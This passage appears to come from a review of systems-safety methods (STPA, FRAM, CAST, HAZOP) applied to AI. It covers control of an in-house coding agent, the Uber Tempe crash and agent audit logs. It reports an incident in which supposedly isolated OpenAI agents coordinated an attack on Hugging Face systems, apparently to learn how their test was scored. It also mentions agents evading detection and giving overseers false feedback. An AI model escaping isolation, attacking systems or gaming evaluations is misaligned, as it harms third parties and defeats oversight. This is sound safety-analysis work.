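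In the last pattern, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code may look for confirmation that the code does what the agent intended, instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues point out that this can affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time. It also weakens the independence assumption in the calculation above, because a convincing explanation could mislead both the developer and the reviewer.

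The team discarded two other patterns. In one, data left the company as a side effect of the agent's work, which they found unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The other, the gradual decline of the control infrastructure, turned out to be a matter of ordinary software maintenance. Reporting these rejections makes the analysis more credible because it shows that the team did not accept every pattern the method suggested.

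FRAM also fits an AI agent less well than it fits a human organisation. It normally assumes that technology behaves consistently, but Carlucci and colleagues had to drop this assumption because the agent's output varies as much as a person's. It also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it would not cover an agent that deliberately adapted its behaviour to avoid detection. The four patterns do not require such intent, so a company would have reason to look for them even if it trusted its model. The company would need another method to analyse a strategic adversary. The STPA partly addresses this by including a scenario in which an overseer receives false feedback.

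### Evidence that only the company has

FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how people are supposed to work. They found more public information than they had expected, enough to draw a plausible control structure and identify hazards. They could not confirm that any of the hazards or patterns occurs at a real company.

For the same reason, Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their results. Ranking requires information about how often problems occur and how serious they are, and only the developers have it. This is sensible, but it leaves a company with eight hazards, 22 unsafe control actions and four patterns, and no indication of where to start. The results also depend on the analysts' judgement. Carlucci and colleagues expect that another team with the same sources would plausibly draw a different control structure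 and find different hazards.

They recommend that regulators ask for operational figures as well as written frameworks. A company can truthfully state that people review the agent's code whether each reviewer handles ten changes a day or a hundred. The more useful evidence would include:

- the number of agent-written changes compared with the reviewers' capacity;
- the quality of a sample of reviews;
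- the share of activity that the monitors cover;
- the time from an alert to an intervention;
- the number and age of exceptions to the permission rules.

Some of these figures could help an attacker, so Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing only summaries or redacted figures and giving the full data to a designated auditor in confidence. Current AI regulation generally does not require such disclosures, although SB 53 and the EU's rules require developers to publish safety frameworks.

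The company could also use the figures to test for the four FRAM patterns. If permission exceptions accumulate while review quality falls, drift is a plausible explanation. If both stay stable for a year as use of the agent grows, the company has some evidence that it is controlling drift.

### Using STPA in safety frameworks and safety cases

A developer would also need to connect the results to the documents it already uses to make decisions. Simon Mylius examines this in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). As a demonstration, Mylius analyses an internal research agent that might leak a company's code, and identifies technical, human and organisational causes.

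Frontier developers mostly build their safety frameworks around *capability thresholds*, levels of capability at which the company commits to certain protective measures. Mylius observes that the published frameworks mention expert workshops and internal discussions for identifying hazards, but do not describe a systematic method. STPA could supply one, and the frameworks could supply information for the STPA. The table lists some of the links Mylius proposes between STPA and the frameworks.

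| Part of the framework | What STPA could contribute | What STPA could receive |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Places where an unsafe control action depends on a capability, so the company needs a threshold | The capability levels that help determine when an action is unsafe |
| Model evaluations | Limits on capability that the control structure relies on and the company should test | Test results that update the controllers' process models |
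| Emergency procedures | Unsafe control actions that call for a procedure | Control actions to add to the diagram |
| Monitoring | Gaps in feedback that monitoring could fill | Feedback channels to add to the diagram |
| External scrutiny | Gaps in feedback that call for an outside check | Outside requests, as control actions, and the company's replies, as feedback |

The late stop command shows how this analysis could be linked to capability thresholds. Suppose the company needs 51 minutes to stop an agent, and relies on the agent being unable to complete a damaging series of changes in that time. The company could make that assumption a threshold and test each new model against it. If a model could finish in 40 minutes, the company would have to speed up its response or restrict the model. A threshold based only on the model's general coding ability might not reveal the problem, because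 it would not include the company's response time.

Mylius also explains how to use STPA to build a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The argument follows the steps of STPA from the losses down. For the coding agent, one branch might read:

1. The agent is safe to use inside the company, provided that the company prevents each of the listed losses.
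2. To prevent the loss of control over its code, the company must prevent several hazards, including the agent working faster than people can intervene.
3. The stop command helps to prevent this hazard, but it would be unsafe if it came too late.
4. It could come too late if the duty officer had to wait for a manager's approval.
5. The duty officer now has authority to act alone, and records of practice drills show that the agent stopped in time.

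If the company later restores the manager's approval, readers of the safety case can trace which claims no longer hold. This traceability is the best reason to build a safety case from STPA, because developers often change their models and tools. Without it, staff would have to reread the whole argument after each change or rely on someone remembering why a rule existed.

However well structured a safety case is, it will leave out any hazard missing from the analysts' list. A clean record of drills also proves little, as with the door closings, because 20 successes in a row would still be consistent with a failure rate of 14%. Mylius reports Ryan Greenblatt's view that AI companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that give high assurance, but argues that even then the loss scenarios could improve a company's less formal risk assessments.

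OpenAI has since taken up the idea of safety cases. In its September guidelines, it called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, according to The Indian Express. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced. How useful they are will depend partly on how the company identifies the hazards they cover.

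Mylius answers the objection that existing methods may already be good enough by arguing that a company without a systematic method has difficulty checking what it has missed. That is a fair criticism of unstructured workshops, but STPA only partly solves the problem, because an analyst can work through every control action on a diagram that omits an important controller. Mylius answers the further objection that a qualitative method is subjective by arguing that expert judgement may be the best option when the possible harm is severe and there is little data. This supports using expert judgement, but doesn't show why STPA is preferable to other structured ways of using it.

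Mylius recommends that developers publish their hazard analysis method and that those without a structured one try STPA on a small scale. One or two people would analyse a single threat, interview the staff who know the system, and compare their findings with the hazards the company had already identified. They would also track the cost, a common objection to STPA. The comparison would provide evidence on whether STPA reveals serious problems that a developer's staff did not know about, which neither Mylius nor Carlucci and colleagues could get from public documents. If an incident happened later, investigators could use the control diagram from the STPA to begin a CAST analysis.

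## CAST analyses of AI accidents and incidents

Investigators have used CAST in many industries but rarely on accidents involving AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* lists CAST studies of NASA post-launch failures, the Boeing 737 Max, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. The clearest published example for AI is an analysis of a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, in which an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

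Full CAST analyses of other automated-driving crashes are hard to find, and there seem to be none of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal or of any incident involving a language model. Dobbe's account of the Dutch scandal uses STAMP's conditions for adequate control, but it illustrates hazards designers could have anticipated rather than investigating what each official knew at the time.

### Eight methods applied to one crash

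*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019) applies eight accident analysis methods, including CAST, fault tree analysis and FRAM, to the Tempe crash. Stanton wrote the guide for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring charity that was planning a trial of new ways to investigate road collisions. The final official report on the crash had not yet appeared, so he relied on news coverage and a short preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

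His CAST diagram runs from international bodies down to the car. The table lists the main problems he found at each level. City Safety is the collision-warning and automatic braking system that Volvo installed in the car at the factory.

| Level | Controllers | Problems identified |
|---|---|---|
| International | Volvo, ISO | Volvo let Uber disable City Safety; no standards for safe vehicle automation |
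| Government | Federal and state governments | No rules on risk assessment or safe testing |
| Agencies and associations | State regulators, SAE International, local council | No standards for road testing; a paved strip between the carriageways looked like a crossing |
| Company | Uber | Training did not stop drivers using phones; engineers disabled City Safety |
| Local supervision | Police, Uber supervisors | Police did not detect and arrest the pedestrian, who had taken drugs |
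| Car | Driver, vehicle automation | No warning to the driver; no braking |

Stanton concluded that there were failures at every level, mainly of control rather than feedback. The entry about the police shows the weakness of such a broad search. Almost anyone with some authority could have done something to prevent the death, but arresting more pedestrians would not be a sensible way to make automated cars safer.

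Stanton describes CAST as a control structure followed by a closer analysis of the key people within it, but his case study contains only a diagram and a short commentary. It identifies missing controls but does not explain why the people involved thought their decisions were reasonable, which is the main purpose of the closer analysis.

The guide's recommendations come from AcciMap, a method that Jens Rasmussen developed in the 1990s. An analyst places events and decisions at different levels of a system and draws arrows to show how they influenced each other. Stanton's recommendations include permits for road tests, two drivers in each car with dual controls, a study of the driver's workload, and leaving the car's built-in safety systems on.

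Three experts, including Stanton, then rated the eight methods. Only AcciMap and CAST covered every level from equipment to government. CAST scored worse on practical criteria because it was complex, slow and hard to use. The guide recommended AcciMap. *Models and methods for collision analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2019), a journal article on the comparison, made the same recommendation.

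The comparison is better evidence of how convenient the methods are than of which one finds the causes that matter. The raters scored the methods partly against Rasmussen's seven principles of accident causation, and Stanton acknowledges that it is unsurprising that AcciMap did well on these. The CAST example was also too brief to show what a full investigation would have found.

### The last six seconds

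The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), corrected some of the facts that Stanton had used and contains enough detail to work through CAST's steps in order. The NTSB did not use CAST, so the arrangement below and the inferences about each controller's process model are a reconstruction, not published CAST findings.

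CAST starts at the bottom of the control structure. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour on a lit road at night. Its radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software's process model was wrong about what she was and where she was going.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
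| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately travelling along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Stationary; the car plans to steer around it |
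| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | The software registers an emergency |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | An alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it kept treating the pedestrian as a new object. People typically walk four or five feet a second, so two positions a second apart would have shown her moving steadily towards the car's lane.

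The system also had no built-in assumption that people might cross away from a marked crossing. It could predict such a crossing from someone's movement only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

When the software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. During the delay, the software checked the danger and the operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert her. After the delay, if the software calculated that its permitted braking could not prevent the collision, it would not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

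Removing the delay would not have been enough. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly the braking could increase to 5 m/s³. Even without the delay, reaching full permitted braking would have taken

$$t = \frac{7}{5} = 1.4 \text{ seconds},$$

which is longer than the 1.2 seconds that remained. After the crash, Uber raised the second limit to 20 m/s³, which reduces this time to 0.35 seconds. It also removed the delay, made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed emergency braking to soften an impact.

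City Safety might have prevented the collision, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. City Safety avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results are probably optimistic because the simulation assumed perfectly functioning sensors. However, separate track tests also suggested that the system could have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

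Stanton's guide attributed the disabling of City Safety to concern about an erratic ride. According to the NTSB, Uber and Volvo considered City Safety incompatible with Uber's automated driving system. The two radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brake module could not prioritize between commands if both systems sent them. Leaving City Safety on, as the guide recommends, could therefore have created a new hazard: conflicting commands from the two systems to the same brakes. Uber eventually solved the problem by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority.

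### From the operator to the regulators

The same assumption recurs at several higher levels of the control structure, namely that the person in the driver's seat would deal with whatever the software could not.

| Controller | What it appears to have taken as true | Feedback it lacked or did not use |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The car would cope while she looked away | An alarm when the emergency began; a colleague or supervisor who noticed her inattention |
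| Software developers | An attentive operator would brake in an emergency | Evidence of how attentive operators were in practice |
| Managers of the test programme | One operator with a tablet could do the work of two | Regular review of video from inside the cars |
| State of Arizona | A person in the car provided enough supervision | An application explaining how Uber would manage inattention |
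| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator | Developers could assess their own safety voluntarily | Mandatory safety reports that the regulator evaluated |

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

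Uber banned phone use and could dismiss operators for it, so an investigator using CAST would ask why the ban did not work. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Earlier that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, and nothing had happened. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automation poorly and are worse at noticing failures when they are rare. Each uneventful trip may therefore have strengthened her trust in the car. This helps explain her behaviour without excusing it, and suggests that another warning about phones would not have been enough.

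Her managers could have found out by checking the recordings from the operator-facing camera in each car, but supervisors rarely did so, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even these occasional checks found 18 operators who had broken the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Regular checks would probably have found more. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

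Other feedback could have reassured the managers. In 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's automated cars, another vehicle had hit the test car. Someone who looked only at these figures might conclude that other drivers were the main danger, and would not learn how often an operator had looked away without consequence.

About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the crew from two people to one. A new tablet had made it easier to record unusual events, and having one operator in each car allowed Uber to run more cars. The second person could also notice hazards and remind the first to watch the road. A CAST investigator would ask whether the managers who made this change knew that the software suppressed emergency braking. The investigator would also ask whether the developers reconsidered the suppression once there was only one operator, because each decision was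 easier to defend if another safeguard remained in place.

Uber also knew more about how pedestrians behave than its software accounted for. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from marked crossings, and Uber's trainers used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them. An investigator could ask whether operators' reports of such encounters reached the developers and, if so, why the developers gave other work priority. If the reports never reached them, the missing feedback was inside the company.

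Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management. The same person was therefore responsible for keeping the tests running and for deciding whether they were too risky. After the crash, Uber set up a separate safety department, restored the second operator and installed cameras that alert the operator and supervisor when the operator looks away.

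Arizona had little information with which to question any of this. When Uber began testing there, the state required only that someone inside or outside the car could direct its movement. On 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash, the governor began requiring a written statement of compliance, but only for tests without a person in the car. Because Uber put an operator in the driver's seat, it did not have to submit one.

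At the federal level, NHTSA asked developers for voluntary safety assessments but did not evaluate them. By the time of the final report, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. NHTSA traditionally regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, which left neither clearly responsible for a car driven partly by software and partly by a person. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the assessments mandatory and evaluate them. It also recommended that Arizona require developers to submit applications with a plan for managing operator inattention, and have experts review the applications before granting permits.

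The reconstruction does not support Stanton's conclusion that the failures mainly concerned control rather than feedback. Unwatched recordings, the missing alarm and the lack of information reaching regulators were all feedback problems. He could not have known about some of them from the preliminary evidence.

The NTSB still named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's safety culture and Arizona's oversight as contributing factors. CAST does not rank causes in this way. The ranking made less practical difference than it might seem to, because the NTSB addressed its recommendations to regulators, Uber and an association of state motor vehicle officials, not to the operator. A thorough conventional investigation can therefore reach many of the findings that CAST is meant to produce. In this case, CAST mainly adds questions about why separate teams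 made decisions that all relied on the operator.

### Evidence from a component that nobody can interview

The NTSB could explain much of the software's behaviour because Uber's developers had written explicit rules for discarding an object's earlier positions and suppressing braking. It describes what the software did each time the classification changed, but not why the classifier labelled a woman pushing a bicycle first as a vehicle and then as an unknown object. It treats such errors as an expected limitation of a system under development.

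If a trained network produced those classifications, an investigator would need the exact version of the network, the original sensor data and the network's training records to go further, not just a log containing the label "vehicle". The investigator could then run the network on the same scene with the bicycle removed, or on recordings of other people pushing bicycles. If it recognised people consistently only when they had no bicycle, that would suggest a gap in the training data.

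Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. The software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked soon enough to avoid her. This is encouraging evidence about the newer software, although Uber ran the simulation itself. The simulation does not show which fault caused the death, because Uber had changed several parts of the software at once.

Even ordinary crash evidence can be hard to combine. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) notes that the records are often spread across several devices in a vehicle and that there is no single easy way to tell how much the automation contributed.

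Investigators can at least ask people why an action seemed reasonable, although the answer may be wrong. The Tempe operator said she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed she had not, and the streaming service's records showed a programme was playing. Her account was useful because investigators could compare it with independent evidence.

A language model's explanation needs a similar check. Suppose an agent deletes a backup file and its explanation is that the file was a duplicate. The investigator could restore the original conditions, change the file so it is no longer a duplicate, and run the agent again. The explanation is doubtful if the agent still deletes the file and more plausible if the agent keeps it, but the test does not show that the agent deleted the file for that reason the first time.

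*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) points out that developers usually design agent logs for debugging, so it may be impossible to tell from them who wrote an entry, what order the entries came in, or whether any are missing. The logs are also hard to interpret. On a benchmark the paper cites, the best judge-based methods for reading logs identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the responsible step in only 14.2%.

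The proposed system, Audita, has each agent sign its messages and cite the earlier messages it is acting on. The system seals the record so that later changes are detectable. After an accident, it removes a suspected cause and reruns the sequence to see whether the outcome changes. An exact rerun requires the same model weights, fixed random settings and an otherwise idle server, because processing several requests at once can slightly alter the calculations. Investigators working with a model on another company's servers would usually have to rely on statistical evidence instead.

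Suppose the agent takes the harmful action in 18 of 20 reruns with a suspicious message, and in 6 of 20 without it. The message probably makes the action more likely. But because the agent sometimes takes the action without the message, the investigator cannot be certain that it would have acted differently without the message in the original incident.

Du and Chen also calculate a degree of responsibility,

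$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X|+|W|}.$$

Here $X$ is a minimal set of actions or omissions that would have to change to prevent the outcome, and $W$ is the set of other actions that the calculation must hold fixed. If either of two commands alone would have caused the harm, both must change to prevent it, so each gets a value of ½. Suppose that either an attentive operator or City Safety alone would have prevented the Tempe crash. Changing either omission would have been enough, so each gets a value of 1.

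These values don't show which change would do more to prevent the next crash. Du and Chen mainly want to provide evidence for deciding who is responsible, while CAST is for redesigning the system. Their record also covers only messages sent through the monitored channel. It would omit a manager telling an engineer in the corridor that the test had to finish by Friday, even though that remark might explain more about the crash than any recorded message.

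### Inferring causes from public reports

Most AI incidents never receive an investigation like the one in Tempe. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) proposes a way to learn from public reports instead. "Open source" here means that the information is public, not the software. The reports come from the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI systems.

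The annotator first records the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition, which is usually clear from the reports. The annotator then uses earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal, along with expert knowledge, to infer what technology the system probably used. Finally, the annotator infers technical causes of the failure, such as biased training data. The annotator marks each label "known" or "potential" and attaches the supporting passages and the reasons for the label.

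Pittaras and McGregor had annotated 41 incidents, about 12% of the database. Each incident had an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 technologies and 3.78 failure causes, or 7.41 labels in total. Annotators marked 48.68% of all labels as known, or about 3.61 per incident. If every goal was known, then 2.41 of the 6.21 technology and cause labels per incident were known, or about 39%, and the rest were informed guesses.

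The "potential" label makes this uncertainty visible, but guesses could still reinforce each other. If annotators attribute several early translation failures to biased data, those cases become part of the evidence for explaining the next one. A cause might then appear often in the database partly because annotators assumed it.

The taxonomy lets an annotator look for technical patterns across many incidents, which would take far too long with CAST. But the taxonomy's categories do not include controllers, authority or feedback. Annotators could label the Tempe crash with a classification fault, but could not record Uber's decision to remove the second operator. Pittaras and McGregor recognise that incidents also have organisational causes and plan to add other perspectives.

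### The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident has received much closer scrutiny than most in the database. During a test of their cybersecurity abilities, OpenAI agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August 2026. METR, which evaluates AI models, published a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour.

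METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

In CAST terms, these findings show what the controlled process did and that the overseers' process model was flawed, since the agents were not isolated. METR's conclusion about motive also helps an investigator move up the control structure to the people who designed the test and its scoring. The messages are better evidence than an explanation requested afterwards because the agents produced them at the time, but they do not prove what caused the agents' actions.

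The dates show a problem with feedback. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. An investigator using CAST would need to find out what OpenAI's staff could see during that week. If the monitors produced no alarm, the company needs better monitoring. If an alarm arrived but nobody read it, the company needs to change staffing or priorities. If someone read it but lacked the authority to stop the test, the company needs to change who has that authority.

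The same facts do not show who approved the test, who was watching it, or who could end it. A CAST analysis would also have to explain why those people considered the agents isolated and what evidence supported that view when the test began. As in Tempe, a complete recording is useful feedback during operation only if someone is responsible for looking at it.

OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity addresses part of this, but the 30 minutes begin only when monitoring detects a likely breach. If nothing alerted the staff in July, the rule alone would not have led to an earlier discovery.

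## What STPA found that other methods did not, and what it missed

Published studies often fail to separate three claims about STPA: that people can use it on AI systems, that it finds hazards other methods miss, and that it prevents harm. One completed analysis is enough to support the first claim. The analysis may also list plausible hazards that nobody had listed before, but researchers have to compare STPA with another method on the same system to support the second. Neither result shows that STPA prevents harm, because a plausible hazard may not be real, and a company may do nothing about a real one. Researchers can only show prevention by following what happens after engineers act on the findings.

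Few STPAs of AI systems include a comparison with another method. The most detailed comparisons come from aviation.

### The aviation evaluation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, sponsored an evaluation of STPA by people who regulate and assess aircraft. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) report the results in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*.

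The participants were about 20 FAA specialists and experts from the European and Brazilian aviation authorities, ICAO and NASA. After learning STPA in workshops, they applied it to real systems that other teams had already developed and assessed with standard methods. They learned only afterwards what safety problems had appeared in operation. The original teams had not known about these problems either.

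This design is good because the real problems are a standard independent of either method. Thomas and Van Houdt report that participants used STPA to find real flaws that the original teams had overlooked. However, they do not name the systems or give the number of flaws, so readers can't tell what share of the known problems participants found. They also do not report how many of the participants' other findings were false alarms.

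Most of the detailed results are opinions. At the end of the project, participants answered questions about STPA, and more than two-thirds agreed on each answer. All reported that STPA was better at identifying assumptions about human behaviour and automation. Most believed it would catch the flaws behind the Boeing 737 MAX accidents more reliably than current practice does. But the project had held dedicated discussions of those flaws, so participants already knew about them when they judged whether STPA would find them.

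The evaluation was not independent of the method's supporters. Thomas co-wrote the STPA Handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the project's two sponsors. The exercises were also small, and nobody used STPA on a full certification project. Thomas and Van Houdt say that success is limited without a trained team and an experienced facilitator. That is plausible, but it lets people blame the team whenever an STPA finds little.

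### Comparisons with known outcomes

Thomas and Van Houdt also summarise 60 earlier uses and evaluations of STPA in aviation, three of which are examples of stronger tests.

In a comparison that Thomas presented in 2020, separate teams of professionals analysed a cooling system, including its automation and operators. One team used STPA, another fault tree analysis, and another Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each component or step could fail and work out the effects. The teams did not know that the system had already had serious incidents. Only the STPA team identified the design flaws behind those incidents, including automation that was unsafe in certain conditions and mistaken assumptions about the operators.

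In another case, engineers had assessed a large aircraft's engine controls by standard methods and flown them for two years when an STPA identified 30 further causes of unsafe behaviour, which led to several late design changes. Meanwhile, the FAA approved engine controls with the same intended functions in other aircraft, without an STPA. Aircraft with these controls later had two unexpected shutdowns of both engines. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the STPA had identified the causes years earlier, and the changes made after the second shutdown matched its recommendations.

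This case is the closest the evidence comes to showing that STPA prevents incidents. The analysis identified a real danger before it caused an incident, and acting on the same findings in the other aircraft might have prevented both shutdowns. But Thomas and Van Houdt do not report how the aircraft that received the changes performed afterward. This is also a single case, and STPA's supporters may have chosen to report it because it turned out well.

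The remaining comparison involved an unmanned aircraft that detects and avoids other traffic. Separate expert teams applied STPA and functional hazard analysis (FHA), in which engineers ask how each function could fail and how serious the result would be. The researchers sorted unsafe coordination between controllers into nine types. FHA did not cover five of these at all, and they contained about 45% of the known scenarios. In the other four types, FHA missed 55% of the scenarios that STPA had identified. If both percentages refer to the same set of scenarios, FHA found about a quarter of them:

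$$(1-0.45)\times(1-0.55) \approx 0.25.$$

Because STPA supplied the scenarios, this calculation can show what FHA missed but not what STPA missed. None of the summary's other entries reports a hazard that another method found and STPA did not. Such hazards probably exist, since the drone exercise revealed attacks that the defenders had missed with STPA-Sec, and the study of a frontier AI company used STECA and FRAM alongside STPA for broader coverage.

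The aviation results apply more directly to the system around a learned component than to the component itself. The flaws that standard methods overlooked were mostly missing requirements, confusing procedures and wrong assumptions about people, and a hospital that installs an alert model can have all of these. Engineers could correct the engine controls by writing a new requirement and changing the software. If an STPA shows that a doorway network must not miss passengers in dark coats, developers can write that requirement just as easily, but they can only retrain the network and test whether it does better. The published summary mentions AI in connection with flight testing but gives no results specific to learned components.

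### FMEA and STPA on an image generator

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) directly compares FMEA and STPA by applying both to the text-to-image tools that later became one of the PHASE cases, using the same interviews and artists' workshop. The lead author analysed three stages with each method and did not adapt either one to look for social or ethical risks.

| Stage | FMEA entries | STPA entries | Example from FMEA | Example from STPA |
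|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 | A filter leaves in sensitive data because nobody required its removal | The product team designs a language filter that removes too much data |
| Building the product | 14 | 16 | The prompt filter does not work on Arabic written in Latin letters | New filters block most of the prompts that users want |
| Making a storyboard | 11 | 9 | The artist chooses an image that could harm a particular audience | The client gives the filmmaker the requirements late |

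Each method produced 47 entries. Both also identified a possible problem with the training data that Rismani and colleagues had not seen discussed in connection with image generators. A filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words, or words that only certain social groups use, which could make the finished tool less useful to artists from those groups.

STPA found problems between teams that the FMEA of the same stage did not, such as the late filtering requirements described earlier. The FMEA covered six filtering steps, none of which involved one team briefing another. If the analyst had added "send the filtering requirements" as a step, FMEA could have identified the failure "the requirements arrive late". The difference comes partly from what the analyst chose to include. STPA is still useful in practice because it requires the analyst to ask who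 controls the filters, whereas someone listing the steps of a data pipeline can easily forget the people.

Rismani and colleagues considered FMEA especially thorough on processes. For each filter, the analyst asked whether it could fail completely, work only partly, remove too much or do something unintended. Of the 22 failures in data preparation, 12 had clear social or ethical implications and the other 10 concerned performance, such as image quality.

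The STPA and FMEA results are not independent, because the same person did both analyses and could have carried ideas from one to the other. Rismani and colleagues also name findings that only STPA produced but list none that only FMEA produced, so their comparison can't show what STPA missed.

The researchers checked their findings against research papers and media reports. Some matched known problems, such as filters that let through sexual images. When they found no earlier report, they called the finding new to their knowledge, but the lack of a report does not show that the problem is real. They acknowledge that it is hard to validate predictions of failures that have not happened.

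A company could test the prediction about English words fairly easily by running the filter on 1,000 captions containing new or dialect words and on 1,000 similar captions without them. If the filter removed 30% of the first group and 2% of the second, the filtering problem would be real. The company would still have to find out whether the missing captions affected what artists could make.

### HAZOP on an underwater vehicle

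Hazard and Operability Analysis (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. A team divides a system into parts and applies *guide words* such as "no", "less" and "early" to each one. For example, a team that applies "no" to the flow in a pipe asks what could stop the flow and what would happen next. HAZOP is based on the assumption that problems arise when a system deviates from its design intent.

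*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP for machine learning. Its example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object detector to find its dock. The paper analyses the whole vehicle, the detector's development and the detector's inner workings separately, and adds the guide words "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable". "Perturbed" means that an attacker has altered the data, and "incapable" means that nobody can label part of the data. The first four guide words later became the subtypes of unsafe control action in DeepSTPA.

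The hazards for the whole vehicle included an erratic path when the camera sends no data. Backup acoustic guidance is one way to reduce this danger. The analysis of the development process identified mislabelled images, poisoned training data and hidden backdoors. The analysis of the detector identified unsuitable settings, such as a learning rate high enough to leave some units permanently inactive.

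Qi and colleagues call the problems in development and inside the detector "latent hazards" because they cannot lead directly to an accident. In STPA they would be causes in a loss scenario. Engineers get to labels and settings more quickly with the HAZOP version, and the word "perturbed" reminds them to consider attackers. But Qi and colleagues list no manager or regulator among the system's parts, so the analysis has no obvious place to ask who should have kept a poorly tested vehicle out of the water. An STPA with a wide enough boundary would include the manager or regulator responsible.

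Nobody carried out an STPA of the same vehicle, so these differences are inferred from how the methods work, not from a test. Qi and colleagues directly compare the methods only once, saying that HAZOP is easier to carry out and clearer to communicate, a claim they attribute to another study. They did not compare their list with problems from real dives. Their study shows that a HAZOP-like method can be used on a learned component and identifies plausible hazards, although machine learning engineers would already know about many of them.

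### Reactions from practitioners

A method for finding new hazards helps only if the people who build AI products can use it. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022 about how they managed social and ethical risks and what they thought of FMEA and STPA. The interviewees thought the methods could give their work a useful structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry.

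The interviewees gave first impressions. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with them for ten. None of the interviewees had expertise in safety engineering. Only two were engineers, and most of the others were researchers, advisers or managers. Their reactions help show whether companies might accept STPA, but not whether it finds hazards.

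The interviews are more informative about the problems STPA would have to overcome. The interviewees did not agree on a definition of social and ethical risk. One product manager said that sociologists tend to think about harms and engineers about failures. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products, and some ethics reviews were optional. Interviewees also said that some assessors had no authority to act on their findings, and that it was unclear who was responsible for checking a particular dataset.

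STPA could help with unclear responsibility, because the analyst has to name a controller for each action, but it cannot by itself give an assessor the authority to delay a launch. Martelaro and co-authors, in a study that Rismani and colleagues discuss, were more doubtful. They interviewed eight practitioners and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools cannot readily support machine learning, citing weak incentives, the pace of the industry and the effort needed to make systems robust.

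### What it would take to show prevention

None of these machine learning studies follows a product to see whether an STPA reduced harm. It would be difficult to do so. Suppose 10% of comparable AI products cause a serious incident each year, and STPA halves this to 5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a one-year trial would need approximately

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(0.10\times0.90+0.05\times0.95)}{(0.10-0.05)^2} \approx 431$$

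products in each group. Few regulators could organise such a trial, and the products would change while it was running.

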